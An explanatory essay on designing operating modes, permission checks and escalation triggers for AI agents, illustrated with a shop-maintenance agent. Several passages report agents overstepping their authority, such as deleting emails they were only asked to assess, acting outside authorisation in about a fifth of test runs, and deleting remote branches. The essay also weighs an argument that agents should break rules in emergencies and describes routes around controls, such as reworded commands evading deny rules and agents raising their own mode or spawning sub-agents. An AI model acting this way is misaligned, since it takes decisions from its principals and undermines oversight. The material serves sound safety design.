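# Specifying and verifying when AI agents may act alone and when they must ask a human

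## AI agents, what they are permitted to do, and when they hand over to a person

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions, which ordinary software then carries out. Agents repair code, sort email, book travel and query databases, usually on behalf of a person or a company. Whoever deploys an agent must decide what it may do alone and when it must stop and ask a person. Developers group these decisions into operating modes, which are named sets of permissions, limits and requirements to ask that apply to an agent until somebody changes the mode.

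The word "agent" is used in different ways. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and finds that all of them include some form of autonomous action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the word to the whole system of model and software. For questions of permission, it is useful to distinguish the model from the software, because the model proposes actions and the software can block them.

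### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it read a file or send an email, a developer has to write a program around it, usually called a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a few facts about the environment, such as the current folder. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which requests one action and gives its arguments, such as a command and the folder to run it in. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds before the model produces its closing message, which may be a question to the user.

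A harness can step in between a tool call and its execution. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a developer's account of the decisions behind his own product, treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The harness may run the call, refuse it, or ask a person first.

The harness also keeps a trace, which is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls, their results and any human answers. Without the human answers, a deletion that the owner approved looks the same as one that nobody approved. Joshi's harness keeps an append-only log for each conversation, and it logs an action with side effects before running it, so that a crash should not leave an unrecorded deletion behind. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) makes a related complaint that traditional security logs show investigators that a process started or a file changed, but leave them to work out why.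 OpenAI's Codex logs therefore cover user prompts, approval decisions and tool results. The manual page *Agent approvals & security* says that the log entry for an approval also shows whether a person or a configuration setting gave it. Log export is off by default, so a company that wants to send these logs to its own monitoring systems has to switch it on beforehand.

### Capability, access and scope

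Capability is what the model is good enough to do, such as writing a correct database query. Access is what the harness and the systems around it technically let the agent reach, such as files, networks, accounts and passwords. Scope is what the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, has authorised it to do.

An agent's capability, access and scope can easily differ. A model that writes flawless queries cannot touch a database for which it has no password. By default, Codex can write only inside its working folder and has no network connection, however capable its model is. In conventional software, access closely matches scope because an administrator lists what each role may do and the system blocks everything else. An agent gets most of its authority from instructions in ordinary language, and an instruction like "tidy up my inbox" doesn't specify which actions are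 allowed. The agent's access is often wider than its scope because it has to cover whatever the task might require.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of recommendations, but it has also archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails on its own. Emily checks at once and finds that the archived threads were low priority, the deleted messages were promotions, and she has lost nothing important.

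Something has still gone wrong, and Zhang and colleagues use the law of agency to explain why. In that law, a principal agrees to have another person act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person's most basic duty is to stay within the authority granted. Emily asked for suggestions and kept the deleting for herself, but the agent deleted the messages anyway. It chose the ones she would have chosen, but from her point of view that was luck, since she had no chance to look before they were deleted. She has also learned that asking the agent to "suggest" does not stop it from acting, so next time she must check its work or keep it away from anything that matters. And because this is her work inbox, she may have to answer to others for deletions she never ordered.

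Emily might be grateful to a good human assistant who deleted the promotions without asking, but in that case she has already given the assistant permission, tacitly or over time. She can give the agent the same permission in one sentence. A limit that lapses whenever the outcome is likely to be fine is of little use to her, because it leaves the agent to judge what is fine.

A test that checks only for damage would pass Emily's agent. Zhang and colleagues instead test whether the agent performed an action outside its authorisation, harmful or not, and agents did so in about a fifth of their test runs. Their test environment deliberately leaves the unauthorised action technically possible, because an agent that is able to delete files may not have permission to delete them.

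An agent with more access can do more damage. For example, the owner of an online shop might use an agent to maintain the shop's code. The agent can edit the code, run tests and put new versions live. Because some faults show up only in real orders, its harness also holds a password that lets it read, change and delete data in the live customer database. The owner has authorised the agent to repair the code and to look up orders while it investigates a fault, but every change to customer records needs her approval. Coding agents do sometimes destroy things on shared systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour that includes the deletion of code branches on a remote server.

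### Modes, escalation and the case where nobody answers

An operating mode puts a scope like the shop owner's into practice. In the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic calls the setting that determines which actions the agent can take in a session without asking first a "permission mode". In Manual mode, the harness asks for approval before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network requests. Other modes allow more actions without approval. OpenAI uses two settings for Codex. The sandbox mode limits what commands can technically access, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask.

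How much freedom a mode gives an agent is a separate choice from how capable the model is. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, so a highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy. They rank five levels of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction, which seems closer to a property of the system. The first definition is more useful for someone writing a mode, because it describes something they can set.

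Escalation means handing a decision to a person and holding back the action until they answer. If the shop agent emails the owner that it is deleting duplicate accounts and then deletes them, it has informed her without letting her decide. Some products can also send the question to another model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and Codex users can route approval requests to a reviewer agent. This may be a useful check, but it is not escalation because no person makes the decision.

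An escalation trigger is a condition that requires the agent or the harness to escalate. Some triggers depend on where an action takes effect. In its standard preset, Codex must ask before it edits files outside its working folder or runs a command that needs the network. Other triggers depend on the kind of action. Codex always requires approval to call an outside tool whose own description marks it as destructive. This trigger works only if whoever wrote the description included the label, so an unlabeled delete function may run without approval.

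A shop agent may meet a trigger at three in the morning, when nobody is there to answer. A fallback state is the safe condition an agent enters when it may not continue and nobody answers. Joshi separates watched turns, with a person there to reply, from unwatched ones, which a schedule or another program may have started. He argues that an unwatched turn should immediately refuse everything it would otherwise ask about, because the request would wait forever. He labels this rule "believed", which in his scheme means that the evidence for it falls short of a full, recorded test. The large developers' tools behave similarly. When Claude Code runs in Manual mode without a person at the keyboard, the harness denies calls that need approval unless a rule or program set up in advance approves them. Codex does not run an action if its automatic reviewer runs out of time.

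Refusing the next action does not always leave things safe. If the agent takes the shop offline to install an update and the harness then refuses the command to bring it back online, the owner wakes up to a closed shop. Whoever designs the fallback has to consider the condition of the shop as well as the next tool call.

### Two places to state a mode

A developer can state a mode in words that the model reads, or in software that blocks the action.

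Codex does the first with a message that its harness places ahead of the user's request. According to Bolin, the message contains a description of the sandbox, instructions on when to ask the user for permission to run a command, and the folders where the agent may write. The model may follow these instructions but is not forced to. Anthropic says in its manual page on permissions that instructions in a prompt or a project's instruction file shape what the model tries but don't change what the harness allows.

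Instructions given in conversation can also be lost. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the harness replaces older conversation with a summary, a step developers call compaction. In Claude Code's auto mode, if a user types "don't push", the reviewing model treats that as a reason to block attempts to publish code to the shared server. But the model rereads the limit from the conversation at every check, and compaction can remove the message containing it. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to set a deny rule, a line in the settings that the harness enforces.

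A deny rule applies regardless of what the model has read, but it can miss some routes to the same result. For example, a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the usual form of a command and is not a security boundary around the program. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the tool that runs shell commands, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Joshi set out to hide stored login details from every tool in every mode, but when he assessed his own harness, he found that the rule did not hold.

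Where a limit is set determines what has to be verified. If the shop owner writes "do not change customer records" into the prompt, she needs to know how often the model complies, including when changing a record looks like the quickest fix. She can learn that only by observing it. If she has the harness block the change, she needs to know whether the block covers every route to the database, which somebody can check by inspecting the software, testing it and sometimes proving properties of it. She could also replace the agent's password with a read-only one. If the agent can reach no other password, it can't get around that limit by rewording a command, but the corrections she approves will then need another way to reach the database.

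Most real systems combine the two. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system with two types of policy. One scans the agent's generated code for sensitive tools and pauses until a person approves, unless somebody has configured automatic approval. The other only adds guidance to the tools' descriptions. In the access-control system of *AC4A* (2026), software denies access, and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) determines what the agent does next. The agent may ask the user, or propose the missing permissions and wait for confirmation. In the loosest setting, it retries until the system has granted the permissions automatically, which the paper calls "not secure at all" apart from the logging. What the model is told therefore still matters after software has blocked an action. Joshi thinks that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds,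 but he leaves open whether models retry a refused action by writing it differently.

The two statements can also contradict each other. If the owner switches to a stricter mode halfway through a session, the model may keep following the old text. Codex therefore adds a new permissions message whenever the setting changes. Joshi requires every statement about the session in the prompt to be true, but reports that his harness does not yet meet this requirement.

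### Three questions about the shop agent

The shop owner first has to find out whether she can state the permission exactly. Two honest people could read the same trace and disagree about whether the agent obeyed "leave customer data alone unless you need it". They would disagree far less about "send the database no command that changes a customer record unless the trace already contains the owner's approval of that command". A specification is a statement of permitted behaviour with that degree of exactness. The more exact rule does not cover reading, though, while the original wording also discouraged the agent from reading addresses it had no use for.

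A monitor can check the rule while the agent works. It is a program outside the model that compares each tool call with the specification and can block the call. But it can miss actions the agent causes indirectly. For example, if the agent writes a maintenance script that deletes inactive accounts and the shop's scheduler runs it overnight, the monitor receives only the tool call that edits the file, not the deletions.

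The text of the rules does not show whether the agent and its owner follow them in practice. The model may attempt something the prompt forbids, by a route that the block does not cover. The owner may approve her tenth request of the day without reading it. Someone has to observe both the agent and the owner at work to find out whether these things happen.

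## Defining the modes an agent may work in

The shop owner wants to set the agent's freedom for the night with a single word and know exactly what that word permits. Engineers have built vocabularies for this since the 1970s, mostly numbered scales of autonomy. None of these scales defines a complete mode, but each shows something a mode must specify.

### Scales of autonomy

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything except the execution, which is left to the computer. Over levels 2 to 4 the computer does more of the choosing, from listing options to selecting one, but the human still decides whether to act. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the human approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice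 in time for the human to stop it. From level 7 upwards it acts without telling the human first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

For the shop owner, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because the agent no longer waits for her approval and instead acts unless she objects. An agent that emails "I will delete the duplicate accounts in ten minutes unless you object" is working at level 6. If the email arrives at three in the morning while she is asleep, the agent will treat her silence as permission and delete the accounts.

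SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, ranks driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. The standard adds two ideas that Sheridan and Verplank's scale lacks. The operational design domain is the set of conditions a system is designed for, such as divided highways in daylight. The fallback duty specifies who must act when the system fails or leaves those conditions. At level 3, a person in the vehicle must take over when the system asks. At level 4, the system must reach a "minimal risk condition" without help, for example by stopping at the roadside. A shuttle that circles one campus and a truck that drives itself on highways can both be level 4, so the level means little without the domain. The shop agent's domain might be a test system with invented customers, and its fallback duty would specify who puts the shop back in order if the agent stops halfway through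 a task.

Feng and colleagues rank AI agents by what they leave for the user to do. They keep the model, the tools and the request the same (a report on the economic effects of generative AI) and change only the user's part:

- An operator (level 1) plans the work and calls on the agent for summaries or bits of code.
- A collaborator (level 2) divides the work with the agent and can take over any piece of it.
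- A consultant (level 3) gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over directly.
- An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when it is blocked, because it needs a password, say, or a signature on a consequential action.
- An observer (level 5) can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The difference between levels 3 and 4 can be small in practice. Before writing the final report, a level 3 agent might ask the user what the report should look like, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

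In this scheme, though, the "user" can be another AI agent. A level 4 agent could then get all its approvals from that agent without any person seeing them, so the shop owner can't assume that an "approver" is a person.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to artificial agents in general. At Mirsky's level 3, the agent decides when to hand control back. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound alone and calls the surgeon if it meets unexpected bleeding. Safety at this level depends on a separate skill, recognising that the situation is no longer routine. A robot that stitches well but fails to notice the bleeding is more dangerous than a clumsier one that stops after every stitch. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval.

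### What a single number leaves out

If a supplier tells the shop owner that her agent runs at "level 4", she still doesn't know whether it can reach the live database, how much it may spend, or what it will do if she doesn't answer its questions. Each of these can vary independently.

Researchers on human-machine systems, including Sheridan, raised this objection long before AI agents existed. In 2000 he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens split automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level. Under that scheme, the shop agent could collect and analyse error logs unsupervised, while the owner approved every repair.

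Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil argue in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) that scales modelled on the levels of driving automation often combine what a system can do with what its owner allows it to do. They propose two five-level scales, one for capability (C1 to C5) and one for permission (A1 to A5). Reviewers rate the capability first, which sets the highest permission available. They then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable, and send the system back for redesign if even A1 is too risky.

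The company runs two of its own systems one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out a whole repair, which makes it C4, but the company holds it at A3, where a person supervises it and approves consequential actions. A badly judged repair could corrupt every system that uses the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act as well as advise, but the company restricts it to advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. These examples come from the framework's designers. They show that a large company can use the framework, but they don't compare its decisions with those of any other method.

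Splitting one scale into two also leaves some of the original problem in place. At A3, an action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or have some other safeguard that limits the damage. This level covers both a shop agent that waits for the owner's approval before each command and one that runs commands freely overnight on a test system the owner can reset in the morning. Only the first agent needs the owner to be available while it works.

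Defenders of levels have good replies. Zheng and colleagues keep to five levels because lawyers and risk managers, not only engineers, have to apply the scale, and reviewers tend to misapply or ignore a complicated scheme. There is also evidence that a system's position on a scale predicts how people perform. Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation generally improved routine work but left people less able to cope when it failed. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. SAE also states that a higher number in J3016 does not mean a better system.

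A company with two hundred agents can reasonably use levels to decide which ones need a full review. But the shop owner needs something a harness can enforce, and a harness can't enforce "level 4".

### What a mode must state

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) presents a language for describing how people and agents develop software together. It defines a mode as an identifier, a set of roles and a set of tools. Permissions belong to the mode, not to the roles, so an agent with the title "reviewer" can change code in any mode that includes tools for changing code.

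That definition works inside a larger description that supplies the approvals and constraints. A mode that has to stand alone needs seven entries: the permitted actions, the environment in which they apply, a budget and time limit, the escalation triggers, the fallback state, who may change the mode, and what sub-agents inherit. (A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work.)

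OpenAI (2025) covers most of this list in one passage of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The passage requires the user and the assistant to share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. OpenAI suggests recording this in a form with fields for allowed tools, constraints on those tools, a deadline, a maximum cost, and further details. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a scope that includes three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000, and 24 hours to finish. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* do not name this passage among the changes. The 2025 text warns that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect the document, so the passage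 describes intended behavior.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sorts Claude Code's six modes by what the agent may do without asking. Manual mode allows only reads. `acceptEdits` also allows file edits and common file commands in the working folder, while `plan` lets the agent explore and propose changes before it makes any. `auto` allows everything, subject to checks by a second model. `dontAsk` allows only tools approved beforehand. `bypassPermissions` allows everything, so Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. In every mode, a few actions still prompt the user, and deny rules still block actions.

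None of these modes sets the limits of the agent's environment, which Anthropic leaves to a separate sandbox. The Codex settings show why the approval mode and the sandbox need separate entries. OpenAI names three common approval policies: `untrusted`, under which Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set; `on-request`, under which it asks when it needs to leave the sandbox; and `never`. The `never` policy only turns off the questions, so an agent using it inside a tight sandbox still can't do much. OpenAI uses the term "full access" only for `never` combined with a sandbox setting that removes the file and network boundaries.

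Neither product's definition covers money or time. OpenAI's Model Spec requires every scope to include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until somebody confirms a new scope. But stopping is not always safe, as the earlier closed-shop example showed. OpenAI addresses this in a neighbouring passage, which tells the assistant to prepare for a crash or a stop order before it takes an irreversible step, for example by backing up the data, trying the step as a dry run, or writing down how to reverse it.

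The triggers for asking a human are the hardest part of a mode's definition to get right, and how readily an agent should ask is a separate question. OpenAI warns that if an agent's scope is so narrow that it needs confirmation for trivial actions, the user could get used to confirming everything.

#### Who may change the mode

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, only the original user or developer can widen the scope, even if an action seems to be in the user's best interest. Similarly, Anthropic notes that a person can't change Claude Code's permission mode by asking Claude in chat and has to use the program's own controls. A project's settings files can't start a session in `auto` or `bypassPermissions` either, which seems wise because anyone who contributes to the project, including the agent, might be able to edit those files.

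Lowering an agent's autonomy is easier than raising it. In Anthropic's system, a session starts in Manual if `auto` is selected but unavailable. An administrator who turns `auto` off for an organisation can also remove it from sessions already running.

Mirsky argues that good artificial teammates sometimes need to disobey, and challenges the idea that an agent should never exceed its permissions. One example is a guide dog that refuses when its handler tells it to cross in front of a car. Another is a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. An agent needs no extra permission to refuse an instruction, as the dog does, but the robot goes beyond what its owner allowed because it judges the situation to be an emergency.

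The warehouse example is partly convincing, because an absolute rule would leave the explosives in the fire. But an agent can misjudge an emergency, and an attacker can invent one. A customer could write in an order's notes that hackers are inside the database and the agent must disable all passwords at once. The owner can write the emergencies she foresees into the mode, for example by letting the agent close the checkout page at any hour. The agent then can't respond well to emergencies she didn't foresee, but with a live customer database that is probably better than letting it break the rules whenever it thinks there is an emergency.

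Sub-agents need their own rule because an agent could easily use them to get around all the other rules. OpenAI prohibits agents from starting sub-agents without explicit authorisation. It also requires every sub-agent to work under the same scope as its parent and to respect later changes to that scope, including an order to stop.

### The shop agent's modes

The owner chooses three working modes and a fallback state. The harness blocks any action that the table does not list for the current mode.

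| Mode | Without asking | Only after the owner approves |
|---|---|---|
| HALT | Nothing | Nothing |
| READ | Read the code, the error logs and the test system | Look up a live order |
| SUPERVISED | The same, and edit the repository | Run any command; look up or change live data |
| UNATTENDED | The same, and run commands on the test system | Run commands anywhere else; look up or change live data |

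The repository stores the shop's code. The agent edits its own branch, which is a separate line of changes. The shop's scheduler never runs anything from that branch, so an edit to a maintenance script can't delete accounts overnight. Putting a new version live is a command outside the test system and always needs approval.

UNATTENDED ends after the agent has spent $50 or two hours have passed, whichever comes first. The $50 includes the agent's own use of the model and any paid services, and the two hours include time spent waiting for an answer. If the owner doesn't answer a request within twenty minutes, in any mode, the agent goes to HALT, where it can make no tool calls. If the owner has approved taking the shop offline, her approval also covers the command that reopens it, and the harness runs that command when the agent enters HALT.

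The agent needs approval to access live orders even in READ. The owner had first intended to let it look up orders freely while it investigated a fault. But if READ allowed this and UNATTENDED did not, the agent could get customers' addresses without approval by switching from UNATTENDED to READ, since anything may lower the mode. With the same rule for live orders in all three modes, each mode permits everything that the modes below it permit, so "raise" and "lower" have a definite meaning.

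The modes and the permitted changes between them form a state machine, which is a list of conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another:

```
Raise:  HALT --P--> READ --P--> SUPERVISED --P--> UNATTENDED

Lower:  UNATTENDED --any--> SUPERVISED, READ or HALT
        SUPERVISED --any--> READ or HALT
        READ       --any--> HALT

Start:  every new session and every restart begins in HALT

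P   = the owner raises the mode in the harness's own controls
any = the owner, the agent, the harness, a limit,
      an unanswered request or an error
```

There are nine arrows, few enough to check by hand. We can number the modes from 0 for HALT to 3 for UNATTENDED. Six arrows lead to a lower number, and the three that lead to a higher number are all marked P, which means the owner acted. A restart leads to 0, so it can't raise the mode. Any path that ends at a higher number than it started from must therefore include an arrow marked P, so no path, however long, can raise the mode unless the owner acts.

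Suppose a developer wants to avoid losing a night's work to crashes, so they make the harness resume the mode it was in before an interruption. The owner sets UNATTENDED at 11:00 p.m. By 11:20, the agent has spent its $50 and the limit sends it to HALT. Then something restarts the harness, perhaps a routine software update or a job that the agent itself scheduled on the test system. The harness treats HALT as an interruption, returns to UNATTENDED and resets the counters to zero. If this repeats every twenty minutes until 7:00 a.m., the agent uses 24 budgets, a total of $1,200.

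A harness that checks only whether the owner has ever approved the current mode would have missed this, because at some point that evening she had chosen every mode the agent entered. The rule has to apply to each upward step separately.

The proof also assumes that only the owner can produce a P. If she raises the mode by replying to an email, and the agent can send email from her account, the agent can raise its own mode even though the diagram is still correct.

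The owner also requires that a sub-agent's mode number never exceed its parent's. The harness has to check this when a sub-agent starts and whenever somebody raises its mode. When the parent's mode is lowered, the harness must lower the sub-agents' modes in the same step. Sub-agents also share the parent's limits of $50 and two hours. Otherwise, an agent that starts ten sub-agents would have another $500 to spend. Sub-agents' requests for approval go to the owner, because a parent that could approve them could grant permissions it doesn't have.

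### Mode confusion

A correct state machine doesn't help much if the owner is wrong about which state it is in. Aviation researchers call this mode confusion. The operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another, so the operator's next action has an effect that nobody intended.

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The pilots used the same control to set either a descent angle or a descent rate, depending on the autopilot's mode. The autopilot was in the mode for descent rate, so it took the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper.

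Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied mode errors among airline pilots and described in 1995 how these errors change as automation grows. With a simple machine, the typical error is to do something that would have been right in another mode. Modern autopilots can also change modes without a command from the pilot, for example on reaching a target altitude. The typical error then is failing to notice the change and step in.

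Users of Claude Code can make the older kind of error in several ways. Pressing Shift+Tab usually moves to the next mode. Anthropic warns that if the agent has presented a plan and is waiting for a decision, the same keys approve the plan and the agent starts editing. In Manual mode, the prompt to approve a command can also include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a person who wants to allow one command can change the rules for all later ones. The owner's check would accept both cases because a person pressed the keys.

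The mode names can also mislead. Manual mode's setting is called `default`, but in version 2.1.283 and later, interactive terminal sessions start in `auto` unless a setting overrides this. `plan` normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan, but it does not block them in terminal sessions where bypass permissions are available. A status bar shows the current mode.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, showed how to search for mode confusion systematically. His method uses model checking, in which a program explores every state that a system can reach. Rushby described the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner as one state machine and a pilot's plausible understanding of it as another. He then used the program to run them side by side and look for any sequence of events after which they disagreed. The program found a known problem. If a pilot adjusted the rate of climb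 while the autopilot was levelling off at the chosen altitude, this cancelled the levelling off without the pilot realising, and the aircraft climbed past that altitude.

The shop is small enough to check the same way by hand. Pairing the harness's actual mode with the mode the owner believes it is in gives sixteen combinations. Her belief changes when she sets a mode or reads a notice from the harness. If she remembers what she set and reads the notices in order, the agent can have less freedom than she thinks but never more, because only she can increase it. This rules out six of the sixteen combinations.

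At 11:20 the owner reads that the agent has gone to HALT, so she logs in to the test system to try a repair herself. A feature meant for the developer's convenience restarts the harness, and the agent is soon running commands again on the same machine.

Even in the careful version, she can go to bed believing that the agent is in UNATTENDED when it stopped an hour ago. This isn't dangerous, but the fault is still there in the morning. The harness should therefore send a notice, with the reason, where she will see it whenever it lowers the mode.

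## Deciding when the agent must ask a person

The owner's table lists the actions that always need her approval, but the agent should sometimes ask about actions the table allows. In UNATTENDED, it may edit the shop's code all night without asking, though a one-line question would sometimes save a developer a morning of repairs. If it sends the owner twenty questions a night, however, she might as well do the work herself. She needs escalation triggers for these cases, and a good trigger depends on what the agent lacks when it stops.

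### Reasons to ask

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of 156 short scenarios, gives an agent four possible responses. It can act if it has the permission and the facts it needs. It can ask for permission if the action is clear and possible but the user should approve it first. It can request a fact the task requires. It can also refuse, for example because the action is harmful.

Existing tests usually don't distinguish asking for permission from asking for a fact, although the two need different answers. "May I permanently delete this file?" needs a yes or a no, but if the agent asks which of two files named `final_report.pdf` the user means, the user has to identify one.

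Most of the scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the agent considers the same calendar change, but one user told it to move a meeting to 3 PM and the other only asked it to review tomorrow's conflicts. In another, a user wants generated files cleaned up, and the agent can either move a thumbnail to the Trash, recoverable for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Other pairs vary how much harm a mistake would do, or whether other people will see the result.

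For the shop agent, it helps to separate five reasons to ask:

| Reason | Example | What the owner must supply | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing permission | Merging two customer accounts | Approval | The harness, from the mode's list of actions |
| Missing information | Two tax rates could apply to gift cards | The right rate | Usually only the model |
| Irreversible or costly action | Deleting the only backup | Approval, once she has seen the consequences | The harness, if somebody has labelled the action |
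| Low confidence | A repair that might slow the checkout | Her judgement | The model, or a program that estimates its accuracy |
| Exhausted budget | The agent has spent its $50 | A new budget | The harness, by adding up |

The last column matters because a trigger that depends on the model's own judgement is weaker than one the harness can compute. All ten models Pochampally tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action.

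A budget limits the total risk an agent can take before it must ask the owner. The other triggers miss small risks that add up. Suppose the agent makes forty edits in a night and each is 98% likely to be right. No single edit looks worth a question, but the chance that at least one is wrong is about 55%.

Being confident does not give an agent permission to act. Suppose the agent finds two accounts with the same name, address and card, and estimates a 99.9% chance that they are duplicates. It is very probably right, but the owner has reserved changes to customer records for herself. She may want to write to the customer first, or leave the accounts alone until her accountant has finished with them. The agent's estimate covers only whether the accounts are duplicates, so the owner still decides what to do about them.

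### What a question costs and what it saves

When an action is within its permissions, the agent can decide whether to ask by weighing the benefit of asking against the harm of interrupting someone. Suppose it is rewriting the checkout code and must choose between two readings of a tax rule. It may edit the code, so it could pick one without asking. Let *p* be the probability that its choice is right, *w* the loss from a wrong choice, *c* the loss from interrupting the owner, and *d* the share of the agent's errors that the owner catches when asked.

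```
Expected cost of acting:   (1 - p) · w
Expected cost of asking:   c + (1 - p) · (1 - d) · w

Asking is cheaper when:    (1 - p) · d · w  >  c
```

The second line adds the loss from asking the person to the loss from errors that person still misses. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the rule for when the agent must ask.

If a wrong choice costs $200 of a developer's time, an interruption costs $5, and the owner catches every error, the agent should ask whenever 1 − *p* is greater than 5/200, which means whenever *p* is below 0.975. If she catches only half of the errors, the threshold falls to 0.95, because her answer is worth less. If she catches one in fifty, asking is never worth $5, even when the agent is certain to be wrong. *d* therefore has to be measured in experiments with real reviewers, because assuming that it is 1 will make the agent ask too often.

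The rule also does not account for reviewers who reject correct choices. If the owner rejects 5% of correct choices and each rejection wastes $40, asking costs up to $2 more on average, and the threshold drops from 0.975 to about 0.965.

A bigger problem is that the agent has only an estimate of *p*. Suppose the model reports 0.98 for choices of this kind but is right only 90% of the time. Since 0.98 is above the threshold, the agent acts. If the estimate were correct, acting would cost $4 on average, less than the $5 cost of a question. At 90% accuracy, acting costs 0.1 × $200, or $20, so the owner loses an average of $15 each time the agent acts without asking. Over a hundred such choices, she would pay about $2,000 for errors, compared with $500 if the agent had asked every time.

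Underconfidence costs less than overconfidence, because an agent that asks unnecessarily wastes at most the $5, while one that acts when it should have asked can waste up to $195. If the owner doesn't know whether her model is overconfident or underconfident, she should probably set the threshold on the high side, at least until she gets so many questions that she starts paying less attention to them.

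This calculation is not useful for irreversible actions. If losing the only backup would cost $20,000, the threshold is 0.99975, or one error in four thousand. Checking that a model's confidence is that accurate would take many thousands of comparable cases. It is safer to require approval for every irreversible action, regardless of *p*.

Under this rule, a large penalty for errors cannot replace a permission check. For any *w*, (1 − *p*) · *d* · *w* approaches zero as *p* approaches 1, so a sufficiently confident agent always acts. Permission needs a separate term *v*, the harm to the owner of losing a decision she had kept for herself, whether the action was right or wrong. Asking is then worthwhile when (1 − *p*) · *d* · *w* + *v* exceeds *c*. If *v* is greater than *c*, the agent must ask at any level of confidence. A harness that blocks unapproved actions has the same effect without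 anyone having to estimate *v*.

### From character readers to robots that ask

C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and studied the trade-off between errors and rejections further in 1970. Such a machine could reject an unclear character, passing it to a person instead of guessing. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a fixed threshold, which depends only on the costs. With the shop's costs and a perfect reviewer, the threshold is again 0.975. If the probabilities are correct, Chow's policy makes the fewest errors of any policy that rejects the same share of characters.

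Chow's threshold doesn't depend on who receives the rejected cases. The shop owner can easily tell whether two accounts belong to the same family, but not whether a database query will lock a table. If the agent escalates whatever it finds hard, it will send her queries that she can judge no better than it can. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag addressed this in 2020 with a method for learning to defer. They train a classifier with one extra output, "defer", on examples that include the expert's past answers. The ideal rule defers only when the expert is more likely than the model to be right on that particular case. They proved that their training objective is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the ideal rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

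In terms of the cost rule, Mozannar and Sontag let *d* vary from case to case. To do the same, the shop would need a record of the owner's answers to many comparable questions. The record would be misleading if she had given those answers in the morning, when she was rested, and the agent now asks her at midnight.

Neither method protects the owner from a model with inaccurate probabilities, but conformal prediction offers some protection. Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind used it in 2023 in KnowNo, a system that lets robots ask for help. For example, a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave may find a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model proposes several next actions and scores each one, and the system keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

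The guarantee comes from how the designers set the cut-off. Suppose they want 90% reliability and have 99 practice tasks with known correct actions. They rank the scores the model gave to those correct actions from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the cut-off. If a new task comes from the same source as the practice tasks, the score of its correct action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it reaches the cut-off at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's scores are poor, but more options then pass the cut-off and the robot asks more often.

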